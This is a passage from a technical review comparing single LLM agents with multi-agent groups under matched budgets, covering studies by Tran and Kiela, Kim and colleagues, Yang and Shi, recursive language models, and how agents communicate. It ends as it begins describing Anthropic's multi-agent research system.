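A group of agents usually uses more tokens than one agent on the same job. Many early reports of successful groups did not match budgets, so it is hard to tell whether those groups succeeded because they divided the work or because they used more tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, note that Anthropic attributed much of the apparent advantage of such groups to extra computation. But extra computation does not always help. In a test on simulated Mars rover decisions, described in *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, a group built from GPT-5.5 used 3,160 tokens per question and scored no better overall than a single agent that used 548.

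In fairer comparisons, groups of agents have mostly done worse than a single model. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reviews several of these comparisons. In one from 2024, a model that answered each question several times and kept the most common answer often beat debating agents that had the same number of tokens. In another, from 2026, groups that software had designed automatically mostly did worse than five separate answers from one model, and cost up to ten times as much.

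Researchers can match budgets in several ways, and the choice affects whether one agent or a group does better. In Yang and Shi's pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalise a group for giving every member the same instructions. A limit on written tokens excludes the repeated reading, which the user still pays for. Neither limit includes elapsed time, which may matter more to someone whose agents can work in parallel.

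### One thinking budget, shared five ways

Tran and Kiela limited only thinking tokens, which a model writes while it reasons and before it answers. Either one agent could use the whole budget B, or a group had to share it. They tried five kinds of group:

- In a sequence, a planner splits the question into steps, k workers do one step each with B/k tokens, and a final model turns their results into an answer.
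- With parallel subtasks, the workers do separate parts of the question at the same time.
- With roles, two workers try the whole question, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- In a debate, two workers answer and then criticise each other's answers.
- In an ensemble, several workers answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The questions required several linked facts. An invented example is "Which river runs through the town where the founder of Norway's oldest newspaper was born?" The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to answer from memory. The sequence is the closest of the five to a relay, because each worker saw the question, the plan and the earlier workers' results, but not their reasoning.

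The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue.

| Budget B (tokens) | One agent | Sequence | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
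| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. The sequence never matched it. Debates and ensembles nearly did, but only by using more of the budget B, which was a maximum that no system had to use in full. When B was 10,000, a single Qwen agent used about 1,460 tokens on the MuSiQue questions. Qwen debates used about 4,470 and ensembles about 6,230, and both were slightly less accurate.

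A group can therefore use more tokens than a lone agent will, but this didn't help much here. The clearest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 47.0% at 5,000 tokens and the single agent scored 41.9%. The single agent reached 45.5% when prompted to compare at least two interpretations of the question before answering.

Tran and Kiela also looked at where the sequence went wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, there were 124 MuSiQue questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequence got right. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other things per question as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it often led the workers away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the sequence's thinking but not in its final answer. The same happened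 to the single agent on 9 of the 72.

### The exception at 100 tokens

At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, most of the groups scored higher than the single agent. Tran and Kiela explain this by saying that no model can reason usefully in so few tokens, however it divides them. But some of the groups went over the limit. By the provider's count, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 84 thinking tokens alone and between about 220 and 410 in a group. On FRAMES, its sequence of agents scored 65.4% and its single agent 36.8%.

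The limit did hold for the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek. For them, the sequence's average lead at 100 tokens was about two points, compared with seven across all four models. Even those two points may not come from dividing the work, because the thinking limit doesn't seem to have covered the messages workers wrote to each other. A group with almost no thinking allowance could do some of its reasoning in those messages.

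Google describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide, so the model can go over or under it. At high budgets, the single agent stayed far under. When Tran and Kiela gave a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent a budget of 10,000 tokens, Google's software reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible thinking was only about 360 tokens, the same as with a budget of 1,000. A group makes several calls, each with its own thinking. With a budget of 1,000, a sequence of Gemini 2.5 Pro workers produced about 690 visible thinking tokens, compared with about 390 for the single agent.

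Tran and Kiela could only match the budgets they requested, not what Gemini actually used. This difference probably favoured the groups, so it doesn't explain why a single agent did as well or better at most budgets. They also tested five versions of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit. With four of them, including a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, one agent and the sequence scored within half a point of each other.

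### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as several. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the message a worker passes on.

1. The worker writes M using only C, so any connection between M and Y has to come through C.
2. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
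3. Anyone who has C could write M herself and then answer exactly as the recipient would. The lowest error rate possible with C therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible with M.

A historian who has read all 200 letters could write the note about a planned visit to Leeds, then answer from the note alone. She would do no worse than a colleague who had received only the note, and she might do better with the letters in front of her.

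The argument is correct, but it concerns the best possible use of C. It doesn't include the budget B, so it ignores the work of finding the answer in a long text. A real model may use a long context badly. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, Opus fixed fewer bugs when it could read Haiku's full trajectory than when it got only the edits, although a perfect reader could have ignored the trajectory. Tran and Kiela allow for this by assuming that the model effectively sees a degraded version of C. The theorem shows that the full context is at least as good as either the degraded context or the message, but not which of those two is better.

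The argument also assumes that the single agent can see everything the group sees. It therefore doesn't cover agents that start with different information.

### Damaging the model's reasoning

To test what happens with a degraded context, Tran and Kiela let Qwen think for up to 1,000 tokens about a MuSiQue question, damaged the text of its thinking, and then had it answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

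| Change to the thinking | One agent | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% replaced with random tokens | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% replaced with random tokens | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced with random tokens | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The sequence overtook the single agent only when most of the thinking was masked or random. By then the thinking was hardly helping. The single agent scored 20.0%, the same as with a budget of 100 tokens.

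This is weak evidence that groups cope better with a difficult context. The procedure damaged the thinking but seems to have left the workers' messages intact, so only the sequence of workers had a clean copy of its earlier results. The procedure also did not test long documents. Anchan and Sen's accounts are better evidence on that point, since a chain of fresh agents kept the balance more reliably than one agent with a long conversation.

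### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Tran and Kiela's models only had to think. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that also search, run commands and see the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, normally with three working agents:

- Independent agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
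- In a centralised group, an orchestrator hands out the work, checks the results and can start further rounds.
- In a decentralised group, the agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator, and its agents can also write to each other.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran all nine on four benchmarks and eight of them on two more, which gave 260 configurations, each a combination of model, arrangement and benchmark. The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

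| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Kim and colleagues report relative changes, so they give the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis as a gain of 80.8%, and the fall from 56.8% to 17.0% in Minecraft as a loss of 70.0%. The average change over all the groups and benchmarks was close to zero (−0.3%).

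The two extremes differ in how easily the work divides. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the orchestrator combines them. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, put the materials in the grid, and craft. One group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up the recipe took no time and everyone could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues think that on such tasks the agents use most of their tokens to keep track of the game. Every agent in the group has to repeat this work to orient itself.

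However, the budgets were probably not as equal as intended. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per run. But their listed settings allow a single agent ten steps, while a centralised group of three agents, each taking three steps in each of five rounds, could take 45. In practice, single agents took 7.2 turns on average and centralised groups took 27.7. The two arrangements succeeded almost equally often, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that centralised groups used about three times as many tokens. Yang and Shi also point out that the study describes no token limit enforced during a run.

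If the groups did have a larger total budget, their losses in Minecraft are stronger evidence against using several agents. Their gain in financial analysis is then weaker evidence in favor, because a single agent with 45 steps might have read the filings too.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that groups of agents tend to help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks, and tend to hurt above that. The 45% figure comes from a formula they fitted, not from a sudden change they observed. The formula predicts a configuration's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the arrangement of agents. In it, adding agents has a small general benefit and a penalty that grows with the single agent's score, and the two cancel out at about 45%.

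The true crossing point could be well above or below 45%, because the estimated general benefit is 0.040 with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The evidence for the growing penalty looks strong if the 260 configurations are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but they come from only six benchmarks, and correcting for that raises p to 0.105. The single agent's score by itself remains a strong predictor, but this only shows that all arrangements do better on tasks that are easier for a single agent.

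Yang and Shi explain that luck in the single agent's scores can also distort the comparison. Suppose a single agent and a group are equally good. The group will seem worse where the single agent was lucky and better where it was unlucky. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in single-agent scores, the group's apparent gain will fall by 0.2 points for each additional point the single agent scores, even though the real difference is always zero. This effect may partly explain Kim and colleagues' result.

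They checked the threshold on 16 model-benchmark pairs, using the bug fixes and the command-line jobs, and it gave the right direction in 15. Each pair had only 20 tasks, and the check took the best of four groups, which gave the groups four chances to score well by luck. The formula had also used these results. The office tasks are an exception even in the averages, since a single agent scored 63% and decentralised groups 66%.

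The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems about right. When a single agent already does well, there is less to gain from adding others, but the 45% threshold should not determine whether to use one agent or several.

### What "17.2 times" measures

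Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent groups failed 63.0% (1.18 times the single-agent rate), and centralised groups failed 53.7% (1.01 times).

The larger numbers are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. Each arrangement has one value for all six benchmarks, so the numbers don't show on which tasks errors spread most. By themselves, they had no clear effect on success in the formula. But higher amplification was associated with worse results where the single agent was strong, and that pattern held after the correction for having only six benchmarks.

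There is more direct evidence that checking helps. Centralised groups beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks. They also left out something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. But the independent arrangement is a weak baseline because it joins three outputs without comparing them. Ensembles and Ought's panels at least had a judge or a rule for combining answers.

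### Predicting the score and picking the arrangement

Kim and colleagues tested the formula's predictions by fitting it to four fifths of the configurations and testing it on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been in a test set. The cross-validated R-squared was 0.373, which means the squared errors were 37.3% smaller than those from always guessing the average success rate. The typical error was only about 21% smaller, because the square root of 1 − 0.373 is 0.79. The formula is therefore too imprecise for a developer to predict a success rate with it.

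Measuring how the agents coordinate added very little. A four-parameter formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full formula, which includes the coordination measures, has 20 parameters and reached 0.373.

The formula did much better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best of the five for 87% of the configurations held out of the fit, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. Choosing is easier than predicting scores, because a formula that overestimates all five arrangements by ten points still ranks them correctly. The held-out configurations also came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the formula had already been fitted to other models' results on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it has trouble predicting success rates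 on a benchmark it was not fitted to.

They also tried three newer models on the web searches:

| Model | One agent | Best group | Hybrid, predicted | Hybrid, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The formula ranked the hybrid group first for all three models, but that group was not the best for any of them. The simple threshold predicted these results better, because the two models that scored well below 45% alone gained the most from working in a group. A developer would probably learn more by testing a single agent and one or two kinds of group on a sample of the real tasks than by using the formula.

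### A customer who reveals the task bit by bit

In all six of those benchmarks, the agent gets the whole task at the start. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service tasks, where customers give their information a little at a time. The agent had to help a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company while following a written policy. GPT-5.2 played the customers. In the phone company's tasks, the customer could also change settings on the phone.

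The group was three copies of the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third gave advice on the policy. They shared one limit on written tokens, including hidden reasoning. Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without a limit. They then set the group's limit at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation had used, which favored the group.

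The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Overall, single agents succeeded in 69.8% of 1,950 conversations and groups in 39.4%. About three quarters of the gap came from conversations in which the group ran out of tokens. The group was supposed to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but these fell only from 55 to 43, which could be chance. Conversations that failed because the agents didn't make a change that was needed rose from 126 to 268.

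In only two of the 13 combinations did the single agent score clearly below 45%, so only these tested the rule's prediction that a group should help. Both were with the phone company:

| | One agent | Group | Group without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | 22.7% |

With no limit, the first group matched the single agent but typically used 5.5 times as many tokens. The only tie was GPT-5 nano on the airline tasks, where it scored 42.7% alone and 45.3% in a group. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the group scored ten points higher. This was the study's only clear gain for a group, out of many comparisons. Yang and Shi could not tell whether a group's disadvantage grows as the single agent gets stronger.

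The group they tested also had a serious defect. Its orchestrator could not see the tool definitions, so it often ordered changes that the second agent couldn't carry out. Only 25% of its orders went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix and rerun any group that fell below 90%. Their fix raised the figure to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but they did not rerun the experiment with it.

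Yang and Shi also had a single agent plan and review every turn, much as the group did, with the same allowance. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the phone company, the single agent scored 36.0% and the group 12.0%, using about the same number of tokens. The group therefore did worse because it divided the work, not because it planned and reviewed. The cause was either division in general or one feature of how this group divided the work, which was that the planner couldn't see the tool definitions.

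A better-designed group might do much better, so the result shouldn't count against all groups that serve customers. But Yang and Shi also point out that even a better-designed group can't divide a task in advance when the customer reveals it one message at a time. Kim and colleagues' largest gains came from financial questions that an orchestrator could divide as soon as it read them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. A difference in total budget can't easily explain this loss, because the pair would normally have the larger one.

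## Agents that each see part of the information

Tran and Kiela's argument for using one agent assumes that that agent can see everything the group can. Often no single agent can. A text may be too long for one model, or the agents may start with different facts. They then have to report to one another, and a good answer depends on what they report.

### Summaries of summaries

GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a tree decomposition to get summaries of whole novels from it. Software cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries, about a dozen at a time, repeating this until one was left. For later passages, it also saw as many of the earlier summaries as would fit.

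Christiano co-wrote the paper. Its main aim was supervision. A person could judge each small summary against the short text it came from, without reading the book. Judging summaries of whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

The results matched summaries written by people for about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context. In one version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, two of the eight sentences are about a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. Her story may well have been the main event of one passage, and a model given only that passage has no information about how little her story matters to the book.

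Length is no longer a reason to split a book this way. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can read a million tokens at once, while even a very long book takes only about 600,000. But a person who has to check the summary still has no time to read the book, and that remains a reason to split it.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, split up questions because a model's stated reasoning may not be what led to its answer. For example, if the user hints at a wrong answer, a model may accept it and then write reasoning to support it. In their method, a model breaks the question into subquestions and answers each in a fresh context that contains only that subquestion, so it can't follow a hint it doesn't see. It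 then combines the answers.

They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and with subquestions answered in a single context, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt favours a wrong answer (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
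| Answers that change when the reasoning is given mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

A high figure in the last row is good because it means the model was using its stated reasoning. Most of that improvement came just from writing subquestions. The model resisted misleading prompts only when it used separate contexts, which lowered accuracy by about four points.

The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, from 2023. Current models usually reason at length before they answer, so the benefit and the loss of accuracy may be different now. In Tran and Kiela's more recent work, though, a sequence of workers was also usually less accurate than one agent.

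### Passing a note through a long text

A reader of the second half of a document may need to know what was in the first half. *Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore had models read a document in sequence. Each model read about 8,000 tokens along with the previous model's note, then updated the note. A manager model used the final note to answer a question about the document.

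They tested several arrangements with text-bison, an old Google model, on MuSiQue questions that came with long documents. The chain scored 37.1 out of 100. When the readers reported to the manager separately, the score was 29.4. When each reader answered from its own part and the majority answer was used, the score was 26.7. A single model that read only the first 8,000 tokens scored 26.9, so in this case reading the rest and voting did not improve the score.

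The chain also beat models that could read far more at once. On questions about entire books and film scripts, Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 when it read up to 200,000 tokens directly and 24.0 in a chain. This difference probably overstates the benefit of the chain. Opus scored only 5.9 when it got a short selection of relevant passages, although the weaker text-bison scored 14.2 that way. Long input can't explain that 5.9, but the wording of Opus's answers might, because the score depends on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

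Reading the documents in reverse order cut the chain's MuSiQue score to 29.8. Order can matter because a short note can't hold everything, and what an agent keeps depends on the information it already has. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, improved on the original order by having the chain read strongly related parts close together.

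*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains in general terms when splitting a text helps. Splitting loses connections between the parts, and the manager may combine the reports badly, but a single reader also gets worse as the text gets longer. If the single reader's errors grow faster than the length of the text, and the errors from splitting grow only in proportion to it, splitting must work better beyond some length. In the paper's tests, weaker models that read in parts sometimes beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. Newer models cope better with long texts, so the length at which splitting becomes better has probably increased.

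The instructions to each reader matter too. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one reader has 3, 8 and 9 while another has 5, 7 and 12. If each reports the second-smallest number in its part, the manager gets 8 and 7, but the answer is 5. Each reader has to report its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues used a planning model to rewrite instructions in this way.

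### Models that call other models from code

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the text. The text is stored as a variable in a Python session, and the main model sees only its length, a short excerpt and instructions for reaching the rest. The main model writes code that can search the text, cut it up and call another model on each piece. A short loop can make thousands of calls and store the answers in another variable. The main model doesn't have to read all the answers and, unlike an agent with ordinary subagents, doesn't have to write out each request.

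GPT-5 was the main model, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini was used for the calls. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 reads directly | Code only | Code and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research in 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
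| Labelling entries and counting them (OOLONG) | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Labelling entries and finding pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

In the first two tasks, the answer depends on a few places in the text. Code was enough to find them, and the calls added only three or four points. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had the text in a file and scored 64.0 and 94.0, slightly better than the system with calls. The last two tasks require a judgment about nearly every entry, such as whether a question asks about an abbreviation. A keyword search can't do this reliably, and the calls added 14 to 20 points.

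Zhang and colleagues did not match the budgets. On the counting task, their system cost three times as much as one direct reading, and they did not test GPT-5 with three readings. Costs also varied widely. The median run was cheaper than a direct reading, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average.

They also let the called models write code and make calls of their own. With two further levels of calls, GPT-5's score on pairs rose from 58.0 to 76.0. But when Qwen3-Coder ran the system, one further level lowered its counting score from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level created more chances for them.

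Choosing how to divide a problem was sometimes the hardest part. On a set of long reasoning problems, the system raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

### Later tests of recursive calls

Some models do better without the system. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested two open models on shorter versions of the counting task, up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 when it read the text directly and 60.0 when it used calls. On a simple search for one hidden phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100% reading directly, 85% with one level of calls and 70% with two. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. In one run, the model was supposed to find "magic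 numbers" planted in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

Each of these scores comes from only 20 questions, and formatting explains some of the differences. DeepSeek's counting score rose from 0 without calls to 42.1 with them, but it had found the answers without calls and lost the marks for writing long explanations. Kimi lost marks with calls when it returned a line of code instead of the answer.

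*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared a system that makes recursive calls with one that also handles the text through code but makes no calls. On texts of at least 131,000 tokens, the system without calls could do better and finish sooner, and most of the gain over direct reading came from using code. This result fits the first two tasks in the table better than the last two, where calls made a clear difference.

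Calling a full agent may work better than calling a bare model. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a GPT-5 agent writes a script that starts other agents, each with its own files and tools. This setup scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG questions, compared with 71.8% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex using the same model. Training also helps. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 records of a larger model using their system, the small model's scores with the system rose by a median of 28%.

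### Two weak clues and one strong one

In all these systems, a manager or main model collects the results. Voting is a simpler way to combine agents' work, but it can produce a wrong answer even when every agent reasons perfectly.

Suppose three agents divide the historian's 200 letters among themselves to find out whether the writer met her sister in 1912. Before any of them reads a letter, the probability that she did is 50%.

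| Agent | Clue | Odds that they met, from this clue alone | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In June the writer complains that her sister never writes | 2 to 3 | No |
| B | No letter from that summer mentions a journey | 2 to 3 | No |
| C | A Leeds landlady thanks both sisters for their visit | 9 to 1 | Yes |

Two of the three agents put the probability that the meeting took place at 40%, and the third puts it at 90%, so they vote two to one that it did not. If their clues are independent, the combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 × 9 = 4, or four to one that it did, which gives the majority an 80% chance of being wrong. The vote discards the strength of each clue. If the agents had reported their probabilities, anyone could have converted them to odds and multiplied them. A simple average of the probabilities would also favour "yes", but only at 57%.

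Agents could also talk before voting, but this often fails because they don't mention their clues. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of agents on 65 problems in which the facts everyone knew pointed to a wrong answer. In one, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people. The right choice is the hill, but all four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Only one agent knows that the river has almost reached the bridge to the west, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

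Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On a subset of 18 problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 3.7% to 92.6% when the software made every agent state all its facts at the start, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Under a looser rule, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong, and accuracy rose to 80.0%.

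Larger groups needed such rules even more. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the two sizes worked on different problems. People had similar trouble on three of the problems. They answered correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

### Format, selection and use

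When a group gets a wrong answer, it can be hard to tell which step failed. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three possibilities: the format can't hold what the recipient needs, the sender leaves out relevant evidence, or the recipient misuses what arrives. They generated test cases from known probabilities and rules, so they could calculate the exact answer to each. They also checked which facts reached the final reader. Most tests used two fairly small Qwen3.5 models.

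In a test of the format, one agent saw a customer's order and another saw the specifications of the product delivered. The connector, for example, could be one of two equally likely types. Whichever type an agent sees, it correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and product match. Those two reports can't settle whether the connectors match, but the two types would. In the full task, which also covered capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the facts gave it in all 60. The Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so all 16 errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts. Ought's judges had a similar problem when no short quotation could show that the film's activists were adults.

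Probabilities are enough when the private clues are independent, as in the example of the letters, but the group must not count shared evidence more than once. For n agents, the correct rule is

combined odds = product of the agents' odds ÷ (odds from shared evidence)^(n − 1)

In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each have a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all see the same inspection of a machine. Suppose the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 that the machine is faulty, and two sensors agree with it while one disagrees. The two agents whose sensors agree each get odds of 7 to 1, and the third gets 9 to 7. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 63 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds, 7 to 1.

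In a test of selection, one agent had a manual listing 16 or 64 error codes, with a yes-or-no decision for each, and another agent knew which code had come up. With a limit of 64 tokens, the agent with the manual could send only seven entries. The decision was right in 74 of 100 cases when that agent had to send entries without knowing the code, and in every case when the other agent named the code first. In principle, a sender who doesn't know the code needs about 64 bits to cover 64 codes, while naming the code takes six bits and answering takes one.

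Asking first had no advantage when software packed the manual into a compact code, because all the entries then fitted into one message. It also used more computation, although the messages were shorter. The larger Qwen model used 12,203 tokens per case, compared with 4,680 for the single message. The method also depends on the agents asking. Gemma, a small Google model, failed to send the code in 32 of 50 cases and did no better than with a single message.

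The test of use had a manual with 1,024 entries, which fit into 256 tokens in compact form. The reader received the whole manual but was right in only 22 of 25 cases. When it was allowed eight times as much reasoning, it was right in all 25.

| Failure | Errors | Errors after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Format: probabilities in place of facts | 16 of 60 | 0 of 60, with facts |
| Selection: entries sent without knowing the code | 26 of 100 | 0 of 100, asking first |
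| Use: complete manual misread | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25, with more reasoning |

Each failure accounts for all the errors in the test designed to expose it, so the figures don't show how common each failure would be in ordinary work. A less clear-cut result suggests a failure of selection. When agents discussed the orders under a 64-token limit, the larger Qwen model got seven of 60 cases wrong. A necessary fact was missing in all seven, and the model answered the same cases correctly when it had every fact.

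### When a complete message fails its reader

A message can contain everything a reader needs and still be hard to use. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a message's value as how much it can improve the receiver's next decision, minus the burden of dealing with it. In the paper's main tests, a large Qwen model saw the full context and could send up to 128 tokens to a smaller one with a limited view. The smaller model then had to choose an item to work on, such as a file, and an action. The table gives the share of steps on which it got both right.

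| Benchmark | No message | Short message | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (work on code) | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

On ContextBench, the receiver lacked useful information but did worse with the full context than with none. On the other two benchmarks, it already had enough information, and the message made its results worse. The effect depended on which model wrote the message. When another copy of the small model wrote the messages for ToolSandbox, accuracy was 91.7%. With messages from the stronger gpt-5.4, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini improved from 80.3% to 100%.

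A short message works better than the full context if the burden it removes outweighs the information it leaves out and any extra difficulty in reading its form. An incomplete message can therefore be better than the full context. Xie and colleagues prove that a complete message can also be worse. However much a message has to be shortened, there is some task and some reader for which a complete message leads to errors nearly half the time, while the full context leads to none. An extreme example of a complete message that fails is a summary in a language the reader doesn't know.

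The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. When the researchers changed the form of messages but kept the content the same, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and did not change on BFCL.

Eight models received identical messages about ContextBench tasks. GLM-5 identified the right file most often, 74% of the time, but then chose the expected action in only about 55% of those cases. In a related test, some models chose to read the file when the expected action was to edit it. Reading a file before changing it can be sensible, so the scores may exaggerate this failure.

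A message can help at one step and hurt at another, so Xie and colleagues built software that decides at each step whether to send one. On 300 ContextBench steps, accuracy was 65.0% with no messages, 78.7% with a message at every step, and 73.7% when the software decided. Letting the software decide used 46% fewer tokens than always sending a message.

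## Large teams of AI agents on real projects

Since 2025, companies and a few independent programmers have used many agents together on projects too large for a single context window, such as a compiler or a database. Most of the evidence comes from the people who built these teams of agents. They rarely gave a single agent the same job and budget for comparison, so their accounts are demonstrations rather than experiments, but they often describe ways of organizing the agents that failed.

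### A search team that reads more

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans a search, saves the plan outside its context and starts several subagents to search the web. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. No automatic test can tell a good report from a bad one, so Anthropic had a model grade the reports against a list of criteria, and people looked for problems the grader had missed.

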